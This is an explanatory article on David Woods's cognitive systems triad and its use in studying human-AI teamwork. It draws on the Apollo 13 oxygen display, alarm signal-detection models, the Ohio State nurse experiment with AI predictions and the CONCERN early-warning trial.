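# David Woods's Cognitive Systems Triad and Its Use in Analysing Human–AI Systems

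## What is the cognitive systems triad, and where did it come from?

The cognitive systems triad is a framework for studying how people and machines do mental work together, such as monitoring a process, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next. It belongs to cognitive systems engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded in the early 1980s to study people and technology as one system. The triad has three elements: the demands of the world in which the work is done, the agents (people and machines) who do it, and the artifacts through which those agents see the world and act on it. Woods, who developed the framework with Emilie Roth and other colleagues, holds that performance arises from all three together, so studying them one at a time cannot explain it. Researchers first applied the triad to nuclear control rooms, cockpits and operating theatres, where the machine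 agents were autopilots and the expert systems of the 1980s. It is now also used to study people working with modern AI.

### From control rooms to a diagram

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operators misunderstood what was happening inside the plant. Safety theories at the time could not explain how trained people in a room full of instruments had become so confused.

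At the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, Hollnagel, Pedersen and the control engineer Jens Rasmussen were then analysing records of incidents in nuclear plants. They had event reports, interviews, reviews written after the fact, and recordings from several kinds of simulator, but no common way to interpret them. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, describes the procedure they published in 1981. An analyst first puts everything known about one operator's actions on a timeline, then redescribes those actions in general terms (a way of gathering information, say, or a step in solving a problem), then compares many such cases. The result is an account of what competent operators can do in that kind of situation, not tied to the particular plant. Hollnagel recalls the procedure as a practical tool for engineers rather than a model for academics.

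Rasmussen also worried about automation. *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (Flach, 2017) explains that he saw automatic control moving people from direct operation into supervision, and expected situations to arise that the designers of the automatic systems had not foreseen. The supervisors would then have to detect the trouble, diagnose it and improvise. They would depend on the interface to do this, and Rasmussen warned that a designer who guessed wrongly how operators make decisions might leave them worse off than with the old equipment.

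Hollnagel and Woods named the field of cognitive systems engineering in their 1983 paper "Cognitive systems engineering: New wine in new bottles". In the paper, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), they contrasted their approach with earlier research on people and machines, which had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. The field's name can mean systems engineering with some psychology added, which treats a person as one more component, of interest mainly as a source of error. It can also mean the engineering of cognitive systems, where the object of design is the whole system that people and machines form together. Flach reports that the founders always meant the second.

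The triad dates from 1988, when Woods published an early version of the diagram. *Cognitive Engineering: Human Problem Solving with Tools* (Woods and Roth, 1988) examined the fundamental features of the young discipline, and its subtitle already contains most of the triad. In 2002, Woods, Tinapple, Roesler and Feil published the version that later authors tend to reproduce, which has notes around each corner on what belongs there.

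### Cognitive systems, joint cognitive systems and the two books

The triad rests on two definitions, both of which changed over twenty years. In the founders' early wording, which Flach quotes, a cognitive system behaves in a goal-oriented way "based on symbol manipulation", uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions, and can view a problem in more than one way. People obviously met this definition, machines potentially did, and a person and a machine regarded as a whole "definitely" did.

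In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods kept most of this but left out the symbols. He described a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses what it knows about itself and its surroundings to plan, monitor and change its actions. It is both "data- and concept-driven", meaning that it reacts to incoming signals and also looks for things its own ideas lead it to expect. When a human and an artificial cognitive system work together, they form a single, integrated cognitive system.

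Twenty years later, the definition had also dropped any mention of knowledge. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of the founders' two later books, Bade (2008) quotes the 2005 definition: a system that can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" in order to reach "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy here means the drift into disorder, and a system with anti-entropic ends resists it, as an operator does by keeping a reactor within its limits. Sanderson quotes a looser wording from later in the same book, "a simple system capable of anti-entropic behavior", which does not mention experience.

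Applying the 1985 definition requires knowing something about the inside of the system, such as whether it has knowledge of itself, whereas the 2005 definition can be applied by watching what the system does. This change fits Hollnagel's long disagreement with the branch of psychology that explains behaviour as information processing in the head. Bade traces that disagreement back to papers of the 1970s. The change is also convenient for anyone who studies AI, since people who disagree about what a program knows of itself can still agree on whether it keeps a process under control.

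The definition of a joint cognitive system also broadened. In 1985 it meant a person plus an artificial cognitive system. By 2005 it meant a cognitive system together with any other cognitive systems it works with, or with the objects and rules it uses, so both a pilot with a paper checklist and a whole airline count. The analyst has to decide where the system ends for each purpose.

The 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering*, is the theoretical volume, with Hollnagel as principal author. It starts from the growing complexity of work, the trouble caused by clumsy uses of new technology, and the limits of linear and information-processing models. It then describes how joint systems stay in control, including how they keep pace with events. Bade singles out the book's idea of "co-agency", in which person and machine act together on a process, whereas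 most earlier research had treated them as two parties interacting with each other.

Woods was principal author of the 2006 companion, *Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering*, which presents cases and the regularities that Woods and Hollnagel draw from them, some of which they call laws. Its method descends from the Risø procedure. An investigator abstracts a pattern from particular cases and then applies it to a new one. In a passage Sanderson quotes, this second step "puts abstract concepts into empirical jeopardy". The data come from the field's ordinary methods, which the University of St Andrews' handbook entry *Cognitive Systems Engineering* lists as observation, interviews, thinking aloud, questionnaires and card sorting.

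### The three elements and what connects them

Demands are what the world requires of whoever does the work. In *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, a keynote to the Cognitive Science Society, Woods (1994) describes the time pressure, uncertainty, real consequences and, above all, changes of tempo that an observer finds in flight decks, operating rooms and space control centres. Quiet periods, when people set their own pace, give way to busy periods when events set the pace and people have to think more in less time.

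In these places, several people and several agent-like machines share the work of monitoring and diagnosis, inside an organisation that hands out rewards and punishments and sets goals that partly conflict. The artifacts range from AI software to alarms, written procedures and paper notes. The triad draws attention to an artifact's representation, the form in which it shows the world to an agent.

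The first link is between the world and the agents. How hard a problem is depends on who faces it. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, point out that a situation is routine or surprising only relative to the routines people have prepared for it, so specifying a job's demands requires knowing who will do it. Agents also change the world they are watching. In several settings, Woods saw practitioners respond to an anomaly by first checking what other agents had been doing to the process, because either a fault or another agent, possibly a machine, might have caused the odd reading.

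The relation between world and artifact concerns how well the artifact represents the world. A film camera preserves many of the relationships in a scene because of its physics. A computer display has no such tie to its subject, so the designer has to build every connection between what happens on the screen and what happens in the plant. Computers therefore allow both much worse and much better representations than older media. This also means that finding a display's faults requires examining what it represents as well as the display itself.

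Artifacts and agents influence each other. A screen works like a keyhole, showing a small part of a large store of data, so its user has to remember where the rest is and decide where to look next. Users, in turn, rearrange the tool, ignore parts of it, and stick notes to its edges. Woods and colleagues recommend looking for those notes, since each one probably marks something the device requires people to remember.

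### Why the parts do not add up

Each element's effect depends on the others, which is the basis for the central claim that the triad is, in Sanderson's phrase, "not analytically decomposable". One cannot explain performance by studying agents, artifacts and the world separately and then combining the results.

Woods and colleagues give a good reason to believe this. They report that a clumsy device does very little harm in textbook conditions, but more as the workload rises. If someone scored the device on a quiet day, it would do about as well as a better one. The difference would appear only when several things went wrong together, which is when it matters. Statisticians would call this an interaction, meaning that the device has no fixed score that could be added to separate scores for the crew and the difficulty of the day.

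One of their medical cases illustrates the same point. Physicians were using computerised pumps to infuse drugs that act on the heart and blood vessels. The pumps gave no visible sign of what they were delivering, and when a patient's condition changed, physicians concluded that the pump was not the cause, even though it was delivering large amounts of the drug. They treated the changes by other means, and no patient came to harm. Devices like these more or less met the usual guidelines for making data available, legible and accessible, so an inspector who examined one outside clinical use might well have approved it.

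Cases like these show that the interactions can be large and that tests of isolated parts miss them. They don't show that measuring the parts is pointless, and researchers in this tradition do vary one element at a time. Sanderson describes a 1991 experiment in which Kim Vicente built two interfaces for controlling the same thermodynamic process, only one of which was based on a theory of what operators need to see. The experiment compared artifacts while keeping an operator and a process in the study. The claim is best read as a rule about which elements a study must keep together. Sanderson states the rule as it applies to field research: qualified people, authentic problems from their own work, and representative tools. Woods and colleagues prefer simulations called staged worlds, which are built around this rule.

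### The Apollo 13 oxygen display

*Behind Human Error* gives an example in which all three elements can be identified to the second. In April 1970, an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 exploded almost 56 hours into the flight to the Moon. The Houston controller responsible for the spacecraft's electrical and environmental systems had the tank's pressure on the screen at the time.

This example starts with the world. At 55 hours, 54 minutes and 44 seconds, the pressure in oxygen tank 2 was 996 pounds per square inch, which was high but within limits. It peaked at 1,008 one second later, then fell to 19 in about three seconds, by 55:54:48.

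The screen held a page of digital values, which Woods and colleagues have partly reconstructed as it looked before, during and after the explosion. Of the 54 numbers that were changing, two changed anomalously. To catch the event, a controller had to be looking at the right number during the right few seconds, remember its earlier value, know its limit, and recognise the sequence as a rise and a burst. According to Murray and Cox's 1989 history of the Apollo programme, which the book quotes, none of the three people concerned noticed.

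The controller noticed that tank 2 was down at about 19 only after other signs of trouble had appeared. By then it was one abnormality among many, and most of the other controllers had abnormalities of their own. The single reading also did not show how the value had changed, so it could have meant a burst tank, a leak or a broken sensor. The team pursued various hypotheses for 54 minutes before it realised that the command module was failing because of an explosion in the oxygen system.

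Woods and colleagues print the same pressure as a curve over time, and they give three criteria for a better display:

- It should put a value in the context of related values.
- It should highlight change and events, such as an approach to a limit.
- It should show contrast, meaning how the actual course departs from the expected one.

Turning the number red would not be enough, because it would show that something is abnormal but not what it is abnormal compared with. A curve shows the event as a shape, so the controller no longer has to remember earlier values and work out the event from them. The curve also stays on the screen, so someone who looks up ten minutes late still sees the rise and the plunge. Murray and Cox thought that anyone who had seen that sequence could have deduced the explosion, and that from there it was a "comparatively small leap" to explaining the failures elsewhere.

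Nobody reran the mission with a different screen, so we don't know how much of the 54 minutes was due to showing the data as digits. Some of that time might have gone on disbelief however good the display was. The comparison also benefits from hindsight, because anyone who draws the curve today knows to draw the one for tank 2. A designer in the 1960s would have had to choose which readings to plot in advance, and 54 small curves might have been nearly as hard to watch as 54 numbers. Woods and colleagues more or less concede this when they say that the designer has to identify the operationally interesting changes beforehand, and that what is interesting depends on the context.

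The case still illustrates the triad well. The same controllers would probably have caught a leak that took several hours, even with the same page of digits. They would probably also have understood the explosion sooner if the pressure had been plotted. It is hard to say which of the three elements failed, and in Woods's view the question has no good answer.

### Extending reach and interpreting the world

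In their 2005 book, Hollnagel and Woods use two terms from the philosopher Don Ihde to describe how an artifact affects a person's contact with the world. In an embodiment relation, the artifact extends the body and amplifies what its user can do. Someone who feels the ground through a walking stick attends to the ground rather than the stick. In a hermeneutic relation (the word comes from the interpretation of texts), the artifact stands between the person and the process and interprets the process for them. Someone who reads a thermometer indoors learns that it is cold outside without feeling the cold. In a passage that Bade quotes, the operator has moved from experiencing the world through the artifact to "an experience of the artefact embedding the world", and may end up with "representation-dependent shallow knowledge".

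Hollnagel and Woods prefer tools that extend the operator, and they state the purpose of their field as amplification that results in embodiment. Their reason is that whoever controls a process needs at least as many possible responses as the process has ways of going wrong. A tool that extends the operator adds its own range of responses to the operator's, while one that interprets can limit the operator to the responses its designer thought of. They similarly criticise "user-friendly" menus, which make work easier in situations the designer anticipated but become a "strait-jacket" in others.

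The distinction is useful, but Apollo 13 shows that it can be hard to apply. The controllers were too far away to hear the tank or feel it shake, so they had to interpret signs of what was happening to it. Hollnagel and Woods suggest that the more advanced the interface, the more likely people are to use it as an interpreter. Yet the pressure curve, which involves more processing than the page of digits and more of the designer's judgement about what is interesting, would surely have given the controllers a more direct sense of the tank's condition than the raw numbers they had to decipher.

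It might be better to judge an artifact by whether people can use it to follow the behaviour of the world, and can tell when it is wrong. The amount of processing it does is probably the wrong measure. A curve supports both abilities fairly well. A machine that gives only a finished diagnosis supports them badly, because it doesn't show the course of events that led to the diagnosis. Woods criticised a hypothetical machine of this kind, a computer consultant, in 1985.

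## How can a machine that is usually right make a poor partner?

Woods's computer consultant was an imaginary expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to problems such as medical diagnosis. Its designers had tried to make its answers usually correct and had thought much less about its users. Woods left readers to judge how closely it resembled the products of 1985, but he said people had built expert systems this way and that commercial pressure favoured building more.

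A session with the consultant goes as follows:

1. The user starts the session.
2. The machine decides which data it needs, and the user supplies them.
3. The machine offers a solution, or several ranked by likelihood.
4. The user may ask for an explanation, which usually means a justification of the answer.
5. The user acts on the answer or overrides it.

The machine controls this exchange from the second step on. The user gathers data and filters out bad answers, mainly because the designers did not automate those jobs. Woods described this as using the person "as an interface between the machine and its environment". When users rejected the machine's answers, designers tended to see the users as the problem. One published suggestion was to let physicians enter any facts they considered important, even ones the program would ignore. Woods thought rejection was very often a symptom of poor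 design, such as giving the machine control of the exchange.

Even a good ranked list leaves the user with a hard decision. The most likely diagnosis may not be the one to treat first if a less likely one would kill the patient sooner. Woods also pointed out that the likelihood scores often justified only an order, but the display presented them as measured quantities. A user might then think a score of 0.8 meant twice as much support as 0.4, although the program's method gave no grounds for that. In the triad's terms, this is a fault in the representation, which can mislead people even when the ranking is right.

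### Responsibility without authority

If the machine is wrong, the user is still responsible for the outcome. The user can in principle override it, but Woods doubted that this authority meant much when the only options were to accept or reject a finished answer. He called this a responsibility–authority double bind and expected users to respond in one of two ways. Some would reject everything, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable, while others would accept everything because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally avoid the bind because they hand over both authority and responsibility.

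Woods and colleagues later described how this bind looks to an inquiry after an accident. Even if the machine's output is called "advice", users seem to have erred if they ignored it when it was correct, followed it when it was mistaken, or rightly distrusted it but then failed to solve the problem themselves.

The bind can arise without a computer. After Three Mile Island, managers at one nuclear plant told staff to follow written procedures exactly. But the procedures had gaps and sometimes contradicted each other, and licensed staff could be fined personally for errors. Hirschhorn (1993), summarised by Woods and colleagues, found that the workers had developed a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". So the bind comes partly from how an organisation assigns blame, which a better program would not change.

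For machine advisers, Woods and colleagues rely on a study by Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), "Human interaction with an 'intelligent' machine". They say it found that the partnership is "very brittle" when the machine controls the problem and the person supplies the data. Such a partnership copes badly with novel situations, special local conditions, the person's slips in carrying out the machine's instructions, and bugs in the machine itself. Their summary gives no figures, and they call the results on splitting authority from responsibility limited but consistent. Woods co-wrote both works, so the summary isn't independent support for the study.

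### Filtering answers and keeping the skill to do it

In 1985, researchers knew very little about how well people could tell a machine's correct answers from its wrong ones. Woods suggested that users might notice that an answer looked odd for that type of problem, or remember that the machine usually failed in that situation. Neither cue helps much with a plausible error in an unfamiliar case. Woods and colleagues give the example of a pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood and can be unreliable when blood flow is poor. An anaesthetist who sees a reading of 80% has to decide whether the patient is short of oxygen or the reading is wrong. Someone reviewing AI-written code faces a similar problem.

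Filtering takes expertise, and people develop expertise by solving problems, which the consultant now does for them. Woods quotes a 1984 account in which a program lays out an integrated circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so they have to rethink the whole layout. An engineer who had been laying out circuits by hand would at least be in practice for this.

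Good explanations might preserve some of the skill, but Woods had heard developers object to them on business grounds. Some feared that a series of explanations would reveal enough to help competitors. Others feared that users who became good at diagnosis would leave and start competing businesses.

A careful user can also work out an answer independently and compare it with the machine's. This takes about as much effort as working without the machine. It also produces what Woods called a redundant system, in which both partners do the same job, as opposed to a diverse one, in which they contribute different things. Woods acknowledged that redundancy helps against memory lapses and inconsistency. It helps much less against errors that both partners are likely to make.

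A machine that is usually right can make a poor partner if it fails in the same situations as the people it advises. Woods and colleagues describe a nuclear incident that illustrates this, although it involved no machine adviser. When a tube bursts inside a steam generator, crews recognise the fault early because radiation appears where it should not be. If a power failure has just disabled the radiation monitors, the main remaining clue is an abnormally high water level in one steam generator, and crews take much longer to diagnose the fault, both in simulators and in real accidents. A program that diagnosed ruptures from radiation would fail at the same time as the crew. One that tracked water levels might be slower in most cases, but it would be far more useful in this one.

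### Advice that helps someone think

Woods instead starts by asking what people in a particular job get wrong. A common problem is fixation, in which an operator settles on an early explanation and stops considering others. A machine that gives its own answer could make fixation worse, whereas one that suggests other explanations to check might reduce it. If operators mostly fail to find the relevant data, they need help directing their attention, which a second diagnosis does not provide.

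Woods took his model of good advice from a 1980 study by Alty and Coombs of people seeking help with university computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. The solution usually worked, but it often solved a related problem instead of the one the user had. In the better sessions, the two shared control. The user knew the task, the adviser knew the computer, and each explored some of the other's subject to work out what the problem was.

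A good adviser can answer questions about a plan, such as what would happen if the user carried it out, what has to be true first, and what side effects the user would have to deal with afterwards. Woods saw two ways to provide this help. One was a program that criticises the user's own plan, as Miller's ATTENDING (1983) did for physicians. The other was a graphic display that builds the same knowledge into the user's view of the process. In both, the person remains in charge and the machine assists, much as a member of staff would.

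These studies are weak evidence for a general rule about machines, because a computer help desk is very different from a control room in an emergency. A critic can also be wrong, so its users still have to filter its criticisms. But they can compare those criticisms with their own plan and their reasons for it, while users of the consultant may have nothing to compare its answer with.

### An automated detector followed by a person

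Some of Woods's argument came from a mathematical model published the same year in *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985). The model describes an arrangement common in cockpits and control rooms, in which an automatic detector monitors a process and raises an alarm when its input indicates a problem. A person then examines the data, decides whether the alarm is real, and acts.

Four quantities describe the detector:

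- The hit rate, H, is the share of real faults that set off an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of normal events that set off an alarm.
- The response criterion is the amount of evidence the detector requires before it raises an alarm. A stricter criterion lowers both H and F.
- Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the detector can tell faults from normal events, wherever the criterion lies.

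The standard model assumes that each event gives the detector a reading, and that readings from faults and from normal events follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Moving the criterion changes H and F together and leaves d′ unchanged.

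Designers usually choose the criterion that gives the detector the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this criterion is not the best one for the detector and the person together, and that adjusting it to the person's workload can greatly improve their joint performance.

In a hypothetical plant, 10 out of 1,000 events are faults. The same detector can run with a lenient or a strict criterion. The person on duty has time to check 20 alarms, picks them at random, and judges each one correctly.

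| | Lenient criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 2.93 | about 2.93 |
| Real alarms | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| False alarms | 99 | 9.9 |
| All alarms | about 108 | about 17 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 42% |
| Faults the person finds | about 2 | about 7 |

The strict detector works better when a person has to check the alarms. The person can check all of its alarms but fewer than a fifth of the lenient detector's, and so misses most of the faults the lenient detector catches. On its own, the lenient detector is better if a missed fault is more than about forty times as bad as a false alarm, because it catches about two more faults while raising 89 more false alarms.

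The reversal depends mainly on the limit of 20. Someone who could check more than about 83 alarms would find more faults with the lenient criterion, and someone who could check them all would find 9 or 10. Under these assumptions, the best criterion is the one that produces about as many alarms as the person has time to check.

The result also depends on the person choosing alarms at random. If the detector passed on its readings and the person checked the 20 highest, they would find 7 or 8 faults even under the lenient setting. The example also assumes that the person never finds a fault without an alarm and is equally accurate under both settings. A detector with a hit rate of 95% can be wrong in nine alarms out of ten because faults are rare, and even a small share of 990 normal events is a lot of false alarms.

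### How people respond to false alarms

Real people may stop responding to a detector that is usually wrong, rather than choosing at random which alarms to answer. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four laboratory experiments in which 256 participants used an alarm system in a simulated quality-control job while doing other tasks. The experimenters changed how common faults were, which varied the share of alarms that were real from 10% to 90%. When half or fewer of the alarms were real and participants could not check them against other data, most participants left a significant number unanswered. This was much less common when they could check. The improvement remained when each check took more work, but giving participants another task at the same time affected it. This fits Sorkin and Woods's advice to consider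 the operator's workload when setting the criterion.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007) got a different result in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while they watched a traffic display for possible collisions, with an alert to help them. The alert had about as many misses as false alarms in one experiment and four false alarms for each miss in the other. Pilots complied less readily with the alert that had more false alarms than misses, but they were more accurate with it and did better at the tracking task.

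But conflicts were common in these experiments. In the version with a simple on-off alert and more false alarms, 46 of the 80 aircraft were on a conflicting course, and 42 of the 58 alerts (about 72%) were real. The pilots could also see the traffic for themselves. A lenient criterion is much easier to tolerate under those conditions than when only one event in a hundred is a fault. The results therefore don't contradict the model, but they count against any general rule that fewer alarms are better.

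Wickens and Colcombe also tested an alert with a middle level for uncertain cases and found no overall benefit. In the first experiment, pilots responded to conflicts faster with it when the tracking task was easy, but more slowly when the task was hard. Giving people more of the detector's measurements works well in the arithmetic above, but it may help least when they are already busy.

### When the machine needs no partner

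Woods accepted that a machine can sometimes replace a person instead of working as a partner. If the problem is that the work takes place in a dangerous environment, he wrote, an automated decision system is "a viable solution". The purpose of the design is then to remove people from danger. But he objected to building a diagnosing machine just because human diagnosis could be better, without finding out where people go wrong.

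Later work on the two-detector model strengthens the objection. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best performance that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together. If each has a sensitivity of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a sensitivity of 2 and the person 1, the pair can reach only about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. These figures are probably too high, because Meyer and Kuchar assumed that the person and the aid use independent information, and in practice the two often rely on much the same evidence.

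To get the full benefit, the person also has to give the aid exactly the right weight. Someone who trusts a very good aid too little will make the pair perform worse than the aid would alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people tended to give very good aids too little weight and worthless aids too much. The case for removing the person from the decision is therefore strong when the task is narrow detection and the machine is clearly better at it. Meyer and Kuchar add that their analysis covers only detection. It leaves out workload and other uses of an aid, such as keeping track of the wider situation.

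The calculation also uses a single sensitivity for the machine across all events, which is hard to reconcile with the brittleness that Woods and colleagues describe. Suppose a machine has a sensitivity of 2 on ordinary faults and close to zero on a rare kind that its designers never considered, while a person has a sensitivity of 1 on both. The person adds little on ordinary faults but has nearly all the useful judgement on the rare kind. They can contribute that judgement only if they realise which kind of fault they are facing, and a machine that presents every answer in the same way does little to help them tell.

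## What happens when people and AI are tested together?

Woods's case against the computer consultant was mostly argument, and it may be impossible to test. Scientists normally find out what something does by isolating it. If the triad's three elements cannot be separated, its defenders could explain any result by saying that the elements interacted.

An experimenter can keep all three elements realistic and change one of them. Sanderson notes that in his own work Woods has mostly changed the technology, in line with the title of his 1998 paper, "Designs are hypotheses about how artifacts shape cognition and collaboration". The results of such an experiment can contradict the triad. If a display helped by the same amount whoever used it and whatever problem they faced, the claim that the parts cannot be studied separately would be wrong, at least for that kind of work.

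This reply works less well for some of the laws that Woods and Hollnagel drew from their cases. Under their law of stretched systems, for example, people exploit any improvement in technology to work more intensely and faster, until the system is at capacity again. An afternoon's experiment can't test this, and the law doesn't specify how soon the stretching should happen.

### Staged worlds

In 1985, Woods pointed out that people who study skilled work want control over what happens, realism, and findings that apply elsewhere, but that these are hard to get together. A field study is realistic, but the observer may wait a long time for a rare emergency. A simplified laboratory task gives control, but it removes most of the world's demands and sometimes the real practitioners and tools. In a staged world, which lies between the two, researchers choose a difficult situation, rebuild the parts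 of it that matter, and ask practitioners to deal with it.

In a study published in 2013, Smith and colleagues, including Woods, tested ten paramedics in two simulated emergencies based on actual cases. In one, a middle-aged man had chest pain that looked like a heart attack but came from a blocked artery in the lung. In the other, the paramedic had to look after two shooting victims at once. One had a head wound, was unresponsive and slowly getting worse. The other had a chest wound and was responsive, but might deteriorate suddenly. A computer simulated the patients, and a researcher played the paramedic's less qualified partner.

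The six more experienced paramedics made more assessments than the other four, considered a wider range of diagnoses and identified the blocked artery sooner. They also switched their attention between the shooting victims more often and made more use of their partner. The world and the tools stayed the same, while the agents differed. Because the groups had only six and four people, the study is more useful for describing what experienced paramedics do than for measuring how much difference experience makes.

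### Joint Activity Testing and the nurse experiment

Joint Activity Testing applies the same idea to AI. Researchers at Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab, which Michael Rayo directs, developed it in 2020. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe measuring how well people and machine perform together as the challenge increases, in order to anticipate how they would cope with untested situations. This extrapolation is only as good as the measure of challenge, because a new case may be hard in a way that none of the tested cases were.

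Most of the lab's tests had 20 to 30 participants. Dane Morey, Rayo and Woods published a much larger one in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Every display showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions:

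- no AI;
- an AI prediction, which gave the likelihood of an emergency as a percentage and a solid red bar;
- AI annotations, which highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

In the triad's terms, the cases supplied the demands, the nurses were the human agents, and the display was the artifact. Morey, Rayo and Woods varied both the cases and the display, so they could see whether the effect of one depended on the other.

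*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. No single score could describe the display's effect, because it greatly improved performance with some patients and greatly worsened it with others.

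Participants did well when they rated their concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others. These percentages express the change in concern relative to the gap between the two groups' average ratings without AI. Suppose those averages were 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of four points. A 60% improvement would then be a shift of 2.4 points in the right direction. A 100% decline would be a shift of four points in the wrong direction, enough to lower the rating of a typical emergency to that of a typical stable patient. A 100% decline would not mean that participants made twice as many mistakes.

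The losses were larger than the gains, but part of that difference may come from the scale. In the example, a concern rating of 7 for an emergency can rise by only three points but fall by at least six.

### Why complementary strengths did not combine

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case, and the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses working alone found easy. Each could therefore cover for the other, but only if someone knows which of the two to believe in each case.

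An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two patients are heading for an emergency, so a higher rating is better, and the nurse settles on a rating halfway between their own and the AI's.

| | Nurse alone | AI alone | Halfway between | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient the nurse finds easy | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Patient the AI finds easy | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

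A nurse who always takes the midpoint between their own judgement and the AI's does slightly worse than one with no AI. The strengths of the nurse and the AI combine only in the last column, where the nurse relies on their own judgement for the first patient and on the AI's for the second.

The participants could not do this reliably. Further analysis by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggested that participants often failed to recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong, the filtering problem Woods had raised in 1985. The display gave them little help because it showed misleading predictions in the same kind of red bar as correct ones. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the annotated data did not support the prediction, and Rayo said the bar "swept everything else away".

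Morey, Rayo and Woods think the AI changed how participants thought about the patients. They reject the explanation that participants made too little effort or consciously left the decision to the machine. They may be right, but concern ratings are a poor way to tell these explanations apart. A student who noticed the conflict and decided that the machine probably knew better would give the same rating as one who had stopped seeing any conflict. The difference matters to a designer because the first student might benefit from knowing where the algorithm tends to fail, while the second might need to assess the patient before seeing the prediction.

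### How far the result reaches

Most participants were undergraduates. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, and the researchers write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But twelve licensed nurses are too few to show much about experienced staff. The cases were historical, so nobody could see the patient in person, and no patient's care depended on a rating. Real consequences might make nurses more careful, but a busy shift might make them rely more on the red bar.

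Rayo said that having 462 participants gave the team high confidence in the findings. Having so many participants makes the estimates for these ten patients more precise, but the ten may still not represent everyone in intensive care, and the most misleading predictions concerned only some of them.

The results on the worst cases also don't give the average effect of using such a tool, which depends on how often it misleads people. A rough illustration uses the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and assumes that every prediction is either very good or very bad. If one prediction in ten were bad, participants would still do about 43% better on average than without AI. The average would turn negative only if more than about 36% of predictions were bad. This calculation gives the same weight to a missed emergency as to needless worry about a stable patient, which no hospital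 would accept. Even so, it shows that the results are compatible with a tool that does more good than harm.

A better algorithm would mislead people less often, but Morey argues that no algorithm will ever be perfect, so in safety-critical work the people and the AI together must be able to cope when the AI performs badly.

### A trial on hospital wards

The trial of another early-warning system, CONCERN, measured what happened to patients, which the nurse experiment could not do. CONCERN uses machine learning to analyse how nurses document their care, including how often and when they assess a patient, rather than relying mainly on vital signs. For instance, a worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure in the middle of the night, well before the readings look alarming. CONCERN turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon, which it updates every hour. The icon appears on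 the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, and it doesn't interrupt them.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals, including ordinary wards and intensive care, either to show the icon or to continue as usual. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems between October 2020 and October 2022. *Nature Medicine* published the study in April 2025.

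| First event during the stay | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher |

NEJM Journal Watch puts the death rates at 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or about one fewer death per 250 patients. The trial found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or in readmissions within 30 days. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, report a corrected figure showing that hospital stays were about 4% shorter with CONCERN. They also warn against counting the extra transfers as a harm, because staff may have recognised earlier that these patients needed intensive care.

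The transfers complicate the figure for deaths because the analysis stopped at each patient's first event, so it did not count a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and later died there as a death. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had about 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than that. Even if every extra transfer had ended in death, those deaths would explain less than half of the difference.

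The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red icon led staff to discuss such orders sooner, some dying patients would have been left out of the CONCERN group's count. These are reasons to be cautious about the exact size of the benefit, but the result is still impressive.

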